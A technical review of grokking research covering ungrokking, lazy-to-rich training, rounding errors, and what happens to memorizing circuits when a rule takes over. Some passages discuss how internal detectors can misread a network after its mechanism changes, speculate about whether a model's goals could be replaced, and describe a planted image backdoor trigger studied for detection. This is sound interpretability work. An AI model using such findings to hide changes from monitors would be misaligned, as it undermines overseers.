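The second and third predictions concern what the researchers call ungrokking. If a network that has learned the rule is trained further on a dataset below the critical size, memorization becomes more efficient than the rule, and the network should go back to memorizing. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to almost zero. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100% throughout, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the change.

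The threshold was sharp, and the final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on many other modular arithmetic and rearrangement tasks, and for most of them the threshold was again independent of weight decay. Neural networks often forget old material when they train on new material, but these networks forgot after examples were removed and no new ones were added. This is the best evidence for the theory, which predicted both the threshold and its independence of weight decay in advance.

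The fourth prediction is semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The researchers trained 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one that finished at 83% held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, accuracy rose to around 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then went to 100%.

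Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for a mixture of circuits but did not require one. The results also raise a problem for the idea of a single critical size. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with about 2,000 training pairs, whereas networks that had learned the rule and then lost data ended at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. If the outcome depended only on which circuit was more efficient, the starting point should not matter. With small datasets, the networks that had already learned the rule also ended with lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch did not always find the most efficient solution. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". The theory also does not explain why the delay before grokking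 grows so steeply as the data shrinks.

### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' division network generalized without weight decay. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, also trained a network without weight decay, on division modulo 96. Its training error was nearly zero by about step 5,000, but it generalized only around step 100,000.

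Networks can grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favors the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the takeover depends on the sum of this effect and that of weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows with less weight decay but doesn't stop. However, they did not measure gradient descent's own effect. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the broader evidence shows that weight size and grokking are often correlated, but not whether one causes the other.

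*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) challenges the efficiency theory more directly. In its experiments, a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay grokked while the total size of its weights increased. The increase alone doesn't refute the theory, because scores might grow faster than weights. But the theory also assumes that higher scores always lower the loss. That assumption fails for this network because it was trained on squared error, which penalizes scores above their target as well as below it.

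### Learning new features late

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by distinguishing lazy from rich training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. It keeps its initial features, the quantities it computes from the input, and changes only how much each contributes to the output. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. In this account, a network groks when it first fits its training data with its random initial features and only later learns better ones.

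In their main example, the network has to output half the square of a weighted sum of *D* input numbers. Ignoring constants, a network with fixed features needs around *D*² examples to generalize, while one that learns features needs around *D*. With 100 inputs, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. A lazy network with 1,000 examples can therefore fit them without generalizing, and it generalizes once its features have aligned with the right weighted sum. Without weight decay, only the small training error left after the first fit can drive this change.

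The researchers could lengthen or remove the delay by changing a single number that multiplies the network's output. When this multiplier is large, the network can fit the data with tiny weight changes that barely alter its features, whereas a small multiplier means it has to change its features from the start. Changing only this multiplier made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should study simple linear models first, lists other methods that work the same way, such as smaller starting weights or larger target values. It treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point.

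This account and the efficiency theory mostly address different questions. Varma and colleagues assume that training builds the rule slowly but don't explain why, and a lazy start would be one reason. They expected the slowness on tasks like modular addition to have a cause other than large starting weights, but the transformer result suggests that the scale of the starting weights matters on those tasks too.

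*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sharp change of this kind occurs in a broad class of networks that start with very large weights and train with slight weight decay. At first, tiny changes in the direction of the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network finds the solution that its starting features favor. Meanwhile, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the starting weights. If they begin at *s* times a standard size, they shrink to about *s*·*e*^(−λ*t*) times that size after training time *t*, and reach the standard size at *t* = (ln *s*)/λ. Halving the weight decay doubles this time, as does starting with weights 100 times the standard size instead of 10. The early phase lasts until about then, and soon afterwards the network moves toward solutions that give right answers the largest possible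 lead over wrong ones for a given size of weights.

The late-phase preference is close to efficiency in Varma and colleagues' sense, since it also favors large scores from small weights. Lyu and colleagues derived this preference from a mathematical analysis of training, without assumptions about circuits. When they trained a small network on addition modulo 97 without weight decay, it eventually generalized perfectly, but its accuracy rose gradually. In their analysis, weight decay makes the switch sharp. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift among solutions with zero training loss.

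Neither early nor late training inherently favors correct answers. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the early solution generalizes and the late one doesn't. The network first reached perfect accuracy on training and held-out data, then its held-out accuracy dropped sharply as training continued. They call this "misgrokking".

Later work suggests that features may not stay fixed during the plateau. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split each network into a final linear layer, the readout, and everything before it, which produces the representation. They measured the representation's quality by how well groups of inputs with the same answer could still be separated after a random reduction in the number of dimensions. On modular addition, rearrangement and parity tasks, the representation was improving well before held-out accuracy began to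 rise. Roughly 5% to 50% of the total improvement on held-out inputs came before that point. During the plateau, updates to the readout mostly favored the training examples, and this bias was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

This fits the finding by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan that a separately fitted set of output weights generalizes thousands of updates before the network's own. It rules out only a strict version of the lazy account, in which no features change until accuracy rises, and not a version with slow but steady feature learning. Chou and colleagues also found that some reported cases of grokking may have a different cause. In a well-known example with handwritten digits, earlier researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The representation got worse early in training, and final accuracy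 was about 80%, on a task where a standard older method reaches nearly 98%. The delay disappeared with ordinary settings.

### Rounding errors and growing scores

Weight decay might also help by keeping training numerically stable, apart from any effect on which circuit wins. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that without it, training often breaks down before the network can generalize. Once every training pair is right, the easiest way to lower cross-entropy is to scale up all the scores. In their networks, updates to the last layer pointed almost entirely in this direction. The right answer's lead eventually becomes so large that the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero. The right answer's part of the gradient then vanishes, and learning stops.

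Several experiments support this. Networks trained on somewhat more data began to generalize without weight decay but stopped improving when the rounding errors set in. Calculating with more digits delayed the errors and let the networks generalize further. When the researchers replaced the exponential function in the probability calculation with one that grows more slowly, networks that had previously only memorized grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially.

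In the same paper, Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to training making little progress toward a better solution as long as scaling up the scores lowers the loss. They tested this with a training method that removes the part of each update that only scales the weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of pure memorization. They conclude that weight decay works mainly by preventing rounding errors and limiting the scaling.

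Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the rounding error directly, which makes its effect easier to judge. With 32-bit numbers, the error sets in when the right answer leads the others combined by about 16.6 points. In a run without weight decay on *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, the standard calculation reached this limit around step 1,250, and held-out accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. With the corrected calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%. In runs with weight decay on addition modulo 31, the correction made networks grok faster and raised their average final accuracy from 94% to 100%. It also removed the spikes in training loss, known as slingshots, that some researchers had proposed as the cause of grokking.

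Rounding errors therefore hinder grokking but don't generally cause the delay, since networks with weight decay still grok when the calculation is accurate. They are also unlikely to explain the efficiency results, because both Nanda's and Varma's teams used 64-bit numbers to limit the problem, as Barron and colleagues note. And if weight decay only kept training running, there would be no obvious reason for a network to abandon a working rule when researchers remove training data.

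The experiment that removed scaling may fit the efficiency theory. If updates can't simply enlarge the weights, the loss can fall only if the network gives the correct answer a larger lead with weights of about the same size, which makes it more efficient. Nobody has tested this interpretation by tracking the two circuits under that training method.

### A race that depends on the size of the model

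The remaining ingredient is a difference in how fast the two circuits grow. In the simulation, grokking disappeared when they grew equally fast. Song and Ye (2026) came close to running this test on real networks in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They varied the size of small transformers and measured how many epochs each size took to generalize on modular division and how many it took to memorize an equivalent amount of random data.

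Very small models could neither memorize nor generalize. Somewhat larger ones generalized faster than they could memorize, and on division their generalization was not delayed, even when they had more than enough capacity to store all the training answers. As models grew further, memorization sped up more than generalization did. Near the size where memorization became as fast as generalization, models began to grok in every run.

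Across ten primes, the crossing point almost perfectly predicted the ranking of the model sizes at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), but grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that for primes above about 168, no model of any size would grok in every run. This was roughly right, with five exceptions across 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

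The measured time to generalize comes from runs in which the model may also be memorizing, so it does not fully separate the two processes. The size of the error also changes with the training settings, so each new setting needs its own calibration. Still, the result shows that for grokking to occur, the model must not only be able to memorize but also do so faster than it generalizes.

### What a replacement needs

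These explanations disagree about what slows the rule down and what favors it in the end. They are compatible with one set of conditions under which training replaces a mechanism while accuracy on the training data stays perfect:

1. A second solution exists that fits the training data as well as the first, and the network is able to represent it. Power and colleagues' network may have lacked one for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, where it never got beyond memorization.
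2. Training takes longer to find the second solution. Otherwise the first never dominates, and there is nothing to replace.
3. Some pressure other than accuracy favors the second solution. It can come from weight decay, from tendencies of gradient descent, or from the small error that remains once every answer is right.
4. Training continues for long enough, and its gradients do not vanish through rounding.
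5. The network can get from one solution to the other through mixtures that still answer the training data correctly. The simulation guarantees this by adding the two circuits' scores together. In a real network it depends on how the circuits share weights.

The third condition does not depend on which solution is right on new inputs. In ungrokking, weight decay had favored the rule, but it favored memorization once the dataset was small enough. Ungrokking also shows that a change in the data can take the place of the second condition. Memorization is learned faster than the rule, and it took over late only because the researchers changed the data and thereby changed which solution weight decay favored.

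The replacement may also be gradual. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in accuracy during grokking to modular addition having only two kinds of circuit, an inefficient kind that is learned quickly and an efficient kind that is learned slowly. They expect realistic models to contain many kinds of circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, in which case one mechanism could replace another in a series of small steps. Some of the semi-grokking runs may be a small example. Their accuracy rose in several stages, and the researchers suspect that at each stage the network strengthened a more efficient circuit that had taken longer to learn. Whether a model's goals could be replaced this way depends first on whether two different goals can fit the same training data.

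## What becomes of the memorizing circuit

Once a network answers its training examples with a rule, three things can happen to the parts that stored the old answers, and a detector built on those parts fares differently in each case:

- **Removal**: training shrinks their weights until they no longer affect the output. The detector's reading drops to almost nothing.
- **Reuse**: the same neurons or attention heads now work for the new computation. The detector still picks up activity, but the activity means something else.
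- **Persistence**: they still hold the old answers, but other parts of the network now determine the output. The detector's reading is still correct, but it no longer predicts what the network will do.

### Removal on a parity task

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) followed individual neurons through grokking on the sparse parity task. Every input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and had to learn those positions from 1,000 examples.

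To find the part of the network that mattered at each checkpoint, the researchers deleted neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and kept the smallest set that still gave the same answers as the full network. This set shrank by orders of magnitude when held-out accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final sets had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Three values of ±1 can form eight patterns, so a network can compute parity with one neuron per pattern, and the researchers also worked out a version with six. They speculate that their networks use one of these methods.

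Merrill and colleagues then traced the final neurons back through training and compared them with the other neurons. The two groups had similar average weights until shortly before the jump, when the final neurons grew rapidly and most of the others shrank toward zero. The neurons that dominated during memorization grew slightly at first and then became inactive, while the final neurons were inactive during memorization. After the jump, the small set of final neurons alone reproduced the full network's predictions on held-out inputs, and the rest of the network did so less and less well. Merrill and colleagues think the growth in weights probably caused the final neurons to take over, but their evidence is mainly the timing.

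They also found that the older subnetwork is "not exactly memorizing". When they trained a transformer on modular division, its held-out accuracy before grokking was close to zero. On addition, accuracy was above chance and matched the share of held-out pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a stored answer. A network that has stored the answer to 100 + 20, for example, can use it for 20 + 100. The mechanism that grokking replaces may therefore contain a little of the rule's structure.

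A network can lose its stored answers while keeping nearly all its neurons in use. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. When a network had just fitted its training pairs, nearly all these neurons had similar influence on the next layer, judging by their outgoing weights. By the end of training, the circuit had shrunk to the equivalent of about 154 neurons, and about 84 were nearly unused. Most of the shrinking happened during the delay before generalization. The researchers then changed the training method so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. The networks still learned the wave-based algorithm, with held-out accuracy about two percentage points lower, but about 254 neurons stayed in use. Any neurons that had stored answers in those networks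 presumably came to help compute the rule.

### How much memorization is left

Few studies directly measure how much memorization remains after the cleanup phase. The efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues allows for either a small remainder or none. Ungrokking shows that memorization can return, but the network might store the answers afresh instead of reviving an old circuit. Accuracy on ordinary data can't show whether any memorization remains either, because the stored answers and the rule agree on every training pair.

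Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, avoided this problem by putting wrong answers into the training data. The rule can't produce those answers, so the network's accuracy on them measures memorization directly. In their main example, they trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all held-out pairs correctly.

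Some neurons had weights that followed a wave of a single frequency, as the addition algorithm requires, and others had no such pattern. When the researchers deleted the least wave-like neurons first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but still did well on held-out pairs. Deleting the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect. Both mechanisms persisted in this network, in neurons that the researchers could tell apart.

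With strong weight decay, the memorizing neurons disappeared almost entirely. The network first reached high accuracy on both training and held-out pairs. Its training accuracy then suddenly fell from 100% to about 65%, because it had begun to give the correct sums for training pairs labeled with wrong answers. If weight decay can remove stored answers that still reduce the training loss, it can plausibly also remove answers made redundant by learning the rule. On data without wrong labels, that removal would leave accuracy unchanged.

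Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each neuron's output, had a similar effect on the answers but reduced the memorizing neurons' output instead of removing them. Two networks can therefore both ignore the wrong answers they were trained on, even though only one still has its memorizing neurons. This result may not carry over to other designs, because in small transformers and deeper networks, weight decay still suppressed memorization but batch normalization only helped the two mechanisms coexist.

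Memorization and the rule don't always occupy separate parts of a network. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct sum even for the examples with wrong answers, and it began to memorize those answers only after step 5,000. This is not grokking, because the network learned the rule before it memorized the wrong answers.

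Even after that, the network kept computing the correct sums. At a middle layer, the researchers could read the correct first digit from the activations in about 50% of the examples with wrong answers, and the memorized digit in only about 10%. One layer later, these figures were about 0% and 100%. A probe on the middle layer would therefore detect correct addition even though the network goes on to output a different answer.

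Du and colleagues also trained networks on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". To answer by the rule, a network must first find Adam's mentor, but it can recall a memorized answer without this step. When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the network also got worse at giving memorized answers, though less so than at giving answers that used the rule. Its memorization relied partly on the rule's mechanism, so removing that mechanism would damage memorization too.

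### Reuse when a network changes strategy

The most detailed evidence of reuse comes from networks in which the mechanism for recalling stored knowledge develops second. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore label the ninth image correctly either by looking up the label in the prompt or by recalling it from training.

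The researchers used two kinds of test prompt to tell these strategies apart. In one, they relabeled the characters 0 and 1 at random, so recall was useless. In the other, they left out the matching character, so there was nothing to look up. The networks first learned to look up labels, but with much longer training this ability faded and recall slowly improved, while training loss kept falling throughout. Chan and colleagues had run the same experiment in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability to look up labels peaked.

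Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. A penalty on large weights preserved the ability to look up labels, which suggests that lookup needs smaller weights than recall. Wider networks also lost the ability more slowly. Since extra width did not consistently help networks that could only use lookup, the researchers suspect that the two strategies compete for space in the network.

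*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, corrects part of this picture. It studies a transformer with only two layers of attention heads, given prompts that contain two labeled images and a third image, the query. By the end of training, the network used stored knowledge to choose among the labels in the prompt, which is a hybrid strategy rather than pure recall. When the right label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong image, the network picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance.

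| | Earlier strategy: lookup | Later strategy: hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in layer 1 | Pass information about each image to the label after it | Attend to their own position, so each label keeps information about itself |
| Heads in layer 2 | Find the label whose image matches the query, and copy it | Find the label that went with the query's character in training, and copy it |
| Answer when the prompt swaps the two labels | The label in the prompt | The label from training |

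The change of strategy happens in layer 1, while layer 2 does nearly the same job in both strategies. Singh and colleagues showed this by combining layers from different checkpoints of one run. When they put the final layer 2 and output weights into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved much as it had before, except at the very start of training. When they fixed layer 1 and the embedding at one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones, the network still behaved as it had at that checkpoint.

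The shared layer also explains why lookup appears at all, even though training eventually favors the hybrid. Networks struggled to learn lookup from scratch on data that only lookup could solve, but they learned it quickly once the researchers gave them the finished layer 2 from a network that used the hybrid. That layer might have helped only because its network had used lookup earlier in training, so the researchers repeated the test with layers from a network trained on data that lookup could not solve. These layers also helped, but only if they came from between about 10 million and 32 million prompts into training. Later ones had apparently become too specialized. The word "coopetition" in the paper's title refers to the cooperation in layer 2 and competition in layer 1.

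Both strategies select the same label on ordinary training prompts, and someone who monitored only layer 2 would see the same heads attend to that label and copy it before and after the switch. Testing the network on prompts with swapped labels can distinguish the two strategies.

### A new circuit or an existing path

Researchers disagree about whether grokking builds a new mechanism for answering questions that combine two facts. For example, a network might learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and then be asked when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The network can identify Michelle first and then look up her birth year, or it can memorize the answer to the whole question.

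In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, together with many two-step questions. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered more than 99% of the training questions correctly. By then its accuracy on new questions had not exceeded 9.2%, and it became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps.

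To trace the mechanism, the researchers replaced one activation at a time with its value from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the grokked network, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. The activation that holds the bridge entity had very little effect on the answer at the start of grokking, but its effect grew greatly during grokking. The researchers could read the bridge entity from that activation throughout, so the network already had the intermediate result when it was hardly using it.

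Wang and colleagues conclude that the network was "very likely" mostly memorizing whole questions before grokking. They inferred this memorizing circuit from the weak effect of the bridge entity and did not isolate it. They attribute the change to efficiency, because in the network they traced, memorization would have to store about 380,000 facts and answers, while the two-step circuit needs at most 80,000. The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of two-step questions to single facts, and increasing both in proportion did not change it. This fits the efficiency theory, since both circuits then have proportionally more to store, but it means there is no single critical dataset size for this task.

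He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, reach a different conclusion. They also used 40,000 facts, but their transformers apply the same weights at several depths, so later layers can use facts stored for earlier ones. They focused on two-step questions about 2,000 facts that the network had seen only individually in training. The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became consistently readable for these questions, but accuracy settled only after a million steps.

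The researchers then added training questions that used the 2,000 facts in both the first and the second step. The new networks needed no long delay. Within 300,000 training steps, they recovered the bridge entity for every question about these facts that they answered correctly. He and colleagues argue that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same path, which forms early in training, and that grokking gradually fits more of the memorized facts into it.

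The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they use "grokking" for progress on different questions. Wang and colleagues traced delayed improvement on new combinations of facts that the network had already combined in other ways. Their standard transformer never generalized to facts it had seen only individually, even after 2 million training steps, and those are the facts that He and colleagues studied. A network could first build a two-step circuit for the facts it has practiced combining, and later extend it to the rest.

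Their methods also differ. He and colleagues identified the path by reading the bridge entity from the activations, but did not test whether the answer depended on it. In Wang and colleagues' network, the bridge entity was readable long before it had much effect on the answer. Repeating Wang and colleagues' replacement test on the networks with shared weights would help settle when the path starts to control the answers.

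He and colleagues also found that late generalization can occur without a two-step circuit. When they added questions that used the 2,000 facts only in the second step, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the network did not recover the bridge entity as an intermediate step. They call this "fake grokking". These networks could memorize new facts in later training but could not combine them with old ones. Networks with the two-step circuit could combine new facts with old ones, but only when the new fact came first.

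Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared grokking with ordinary training on simpler tasks. They made the same network grok or learn steadily by changing only the size of its starting weights. On addition modulo 113, both kinds of training produced neurons that each worked mainly with one frequency. On a physics task, classifying grids of up and down spins as ordered or not, both produced neurons that tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighboring spins point in opposite directions.

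The encodings could still differ in efficiency. On addition, the researchers could delete more of the smallest weights from some steadily trained networks than from grokked ones before accuracy fell. This advantage disappeared with larger training batches. The comparison shows that networks can implement the same features differently, but because it covers only finished networks, it doesn't show what happened to the stored answers during grokking.

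Manning-Coe and colleagues also tracked the features during training. On addition, the waves sharpened throughout the plateau, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. On the spin task, the neurons' match with the energy did not improve until the plateau ended, and before then the main change was a shrinking of the weights. Networks therefore do not always make hidden progress toward the final mechanism during a plateau.

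### Where "replacement" is the right word

"Replacement" is the right word when a new procedure produces the answers an old one used to produce, and the old one no longer affects them. The old procedure's neurons and attention heads may still be used in a different role, so an algorithm can be replaced without its components being replaced.

| Task | What happens | Is it replacement? |
|---|---|---|
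| Sparse parity | A few neurons take over and the old ones die out | Yes, of both the algorithm and the neurons |
| Modular addition with weight decay | The rule takes over; some neurons fall out of use and others change role | Yes for the algorithm, only partly for the neurons |
| Modular addition with wrong answers and no weight decay | Stored answers and the rule coexist in separate neurons | No |
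| Four-digit addition with wrong answers | Stored answers override the rule on some examples | No, because the network still computes the rule |
| Labeling images from a prompt | Layer 1 changes role and layer 2 keeps its own | Yes for the strategy, no for the circuit as a whole |
| Two-step questions about facts already combined in training | The bridge entity gains control over the answer | Probably, though the evidence for the old circuit is indirect |
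| Two-step questions about facts seen only singly | An existing path extends to more facts | No, if He and colleagues are right |
| Ordered and disordered spins | The match with the energy improves only when the plateau ends | Unclear, because the measurements don't track the old circuit |

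## Circuit changes that continue after the network generalizes

Once a network also answers its held-out pairs correctly, its training and test accuracy are both flat, so they can't reveal further changes inside it. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied stayed in this state for the last 26,000 of its 40,000 epochs. Several studies from 2026 measured what still changes during this period. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things.

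### The mix of frequencies keeps shifting

In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 59. To compare two circuits, Truong breaks each network's embedding down into waves, records each frequency's share of the total strength, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two resulting spectra. For example, a checkpoint with half its strength at frequency 5 and half at frequency 12 would have a similarity of 0.71 to a finished network with all its strength at frequency 5. The similarity is 0 for two networks with no frequency in common and 1 for two with the same mix, regardless of which neurons carry it.

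For multiplication, Truong first has to list the numbers as successive powers of one number, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents, just as 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷. With the numbers in their usual order, two artificial circuits with different frequencies had a similarity of 0.9998, so the measure would have missed the difference. In the new order, their similarity was 0. The measure therefore works only if the researcher already knows what kind of pattern the task produces.

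Truong then compared each network's spectrum during training with its final spectrum. The spectra were still changing when held-out accuracy jumped. Half of the remaining change took a median of 350 further steps, and 90% of it took a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps. All 32 networks on each task followed this pattern.

These percentages are shares of the remaining change, so they don't show how large that change was. A network that only strengthened the frequencies it already used could produce the same percentages as one that dropped a frequency and started using another. Both are plausible, since Nanda and Lieberum saw two frequencies outside the final five compete late in the cleanup phase. Truong also uses the embedding's spectrum as a proxy for the circuit, but a change confined to later layers would not appear in that spectrum.

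### Comparing whole networks without data

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) introduce tensor similarity, a measure that covers all the layers at once. It is the average agreement between two networks' outputs over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For suitable networks, this average can be calculated directly from the weights, without generating any inputs. A score of 1 means the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive constant factor.

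For example, suppose one network has a single hidden unit that multiplies two inputs, *x* and *y*. Another has two hidden units that compute (*x* + *y*)²/4 and −(*x* − *y*)²/4, and it adds the results. Their weights look unrelated, but both networks output *xy*, so their tensor similarity is 1. If the second network also adds *xz*, where *z* is a third input, the similarity drops to 0.71. It drops even if *z* is 0 in every tested example, so that the two networks' outputs on those examples are still identical.

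The algebra works only for multilinear models, which combine their inputs by addition and multiplication alone. It can't handle functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Most networks use such functions, including most of today's leading models.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113 for 100,000 steps and compared all the saved checkpoints with one another. The checkpoints formed three groups, corresponding to the untrained network, memorization and the final solution. The network kept changing after held-out accuracy had jumped to its maximum. Its frequencies settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its lowest point.

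This is evidence that the function was changing, but only indirect evidence that the mechanism was. The random inputs include many that the task never uses, such as one that is partly the number 3 and partly the number 7. The falling loss shows that the scores on real pairs were also changing, even though the answers were not. By design, tensor similarity also ignores how a network divides the work among its neurons, as the example with one unit and two units shows. It therefore can't detect a circuit that moves to other neurons and computes exactly the same thing there.

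Tensor similarity can detect changes that ordinary tests miss. In another experiment, the team trained a network to read digits from photographs of house numbers, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labeled those images 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its held-out accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The team then calculated how sharply different measures separated the checkpoints before this training from those after it. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, and tensor similarity gave 0.24. Restricting tensor similarity to the score for the digit 9 raised the separation to 0.43. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, at 0.62, but that requires already knowing about the diamond.

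### Spreading a finished circuit over more neurons

Sager and colleagues measured the property that tensor similarity leaves out, the division of work among neurons. Their counts of about 154 neurons in use after ordinary training and about 254 with equal learning signals, out of 256, are effective numbers. If *a* is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is:

(sum of all *a*)² / (sum of all *a*²)

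The participation ratio is the effective number of neurons divided by the total number. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 16/4 = 4 effective neurons, so the ratio is 1. Sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 have the same sum but give only 16/10 = 1.6 effective neurons, so the ratio is 0.4.

The difference between 154 and 254 comes from how weight decay interacts with the optimizer, the procedure that turns learning signals into weight updates. These runs used Adam, which makes updates of roughly the same size whether its input is strong or weak, and that input combined the learning signal with weight decay. When a neuron's learning signal is weak, most of each update therefore shrinks its weights, and the neuron gradually falls out of use. The researchers confirmed this by leaving the learning signals unchanged and adjusting each neuron's weight decay, which again left about 254 neurons in use.

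They could also spread out a circuit in a network that had already generalized. They trained networks the ordinary way for 20,000 epochs, then equalized the learning signals and continued. Within 300 epochs, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to more than 243. The reverse switch was much slower. After 30,000 epochs, the number had fallen from about 254 to about 172 and was still falling. Held-out accuracy stayed above 95% throughout both switches.

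Outgoing weights can be misleading on their own, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Sager and colleagues therefore also deleted one neuron at a time and recorded how much the right answer's score changed. After the switch to equal signals, the participation ratio of these effects rose from 0.40 to 0.72, so the computation itself had spread across more neurons. Networks learn the same wave-based algorithm under either learning rule, so the switch probably changed only how the network implements it. That change required deliberately altering the training method.

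### Same answers now, different learning later

The two kinds of circuit behaved differently when Sager and colleagues trained the networks on a new operation. The table shows how many epochs they needed to reach 90% held-out accuracy:

| New operation | Concentrated circuit (about 154 neurons) | Distributed circuit (about 254 neurons) | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
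| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. The concentrated circuit learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the distributed one, mostly because it had spare neurons. When the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons, which left accuracy on addition unchanged, the concentrated network needed 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652. Multiplication needs other features, and the earlier training helped neither circuit learn it. Neither circuit had a consistent advantage on tasks that only relabeled the sums.

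The distributed networks were slightly less accurate on addition, which might have affected the comparison, but the gap also appeared when the researchers continued training the same generalized checkpoint under each of the two learning rules. The concentrated version then learned subtraction in 608 epochs and the distributed version in 1,052, and the concentrated version was faster in all five pairs. Two networks that behave the same now may therefore behave differently after more training, even if they share most of their training history.

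The extracted circuits also differ in size. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the team removed neurons one at a time as long as held-out accuracy stayed at 95%. This left 33 to 98 neurons in the ordinary networks and 138 to 229 in those with equal signals. The size of an extracted circuit therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on what the task requires.

### Why some circuits look settled

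When Sager and colleagues kept the learning rule fixed, the size of the circuit hardly changed after generalization. The participation ratio changed by at most 0.05 between when held-out accuracy reached 95% and the end of training at 20,000 epochs. In longer runs, it was still about 0.60 after 200,000 epochs.

This is compatible with Truong's changing spectra. The participation ratio measures how evenly the work is spread, so it can stay the same when strength moves from frequency 5 to frequency 12 or when one neuron takes over another's role. The spectrum would change in the first case but might not in the second. Timing also matters, because most of the change Truong measured was over within 2,000 steps of the jump in accuracy. A comparison of the same networks at 20,000 and 200,000 steps might have found no change.

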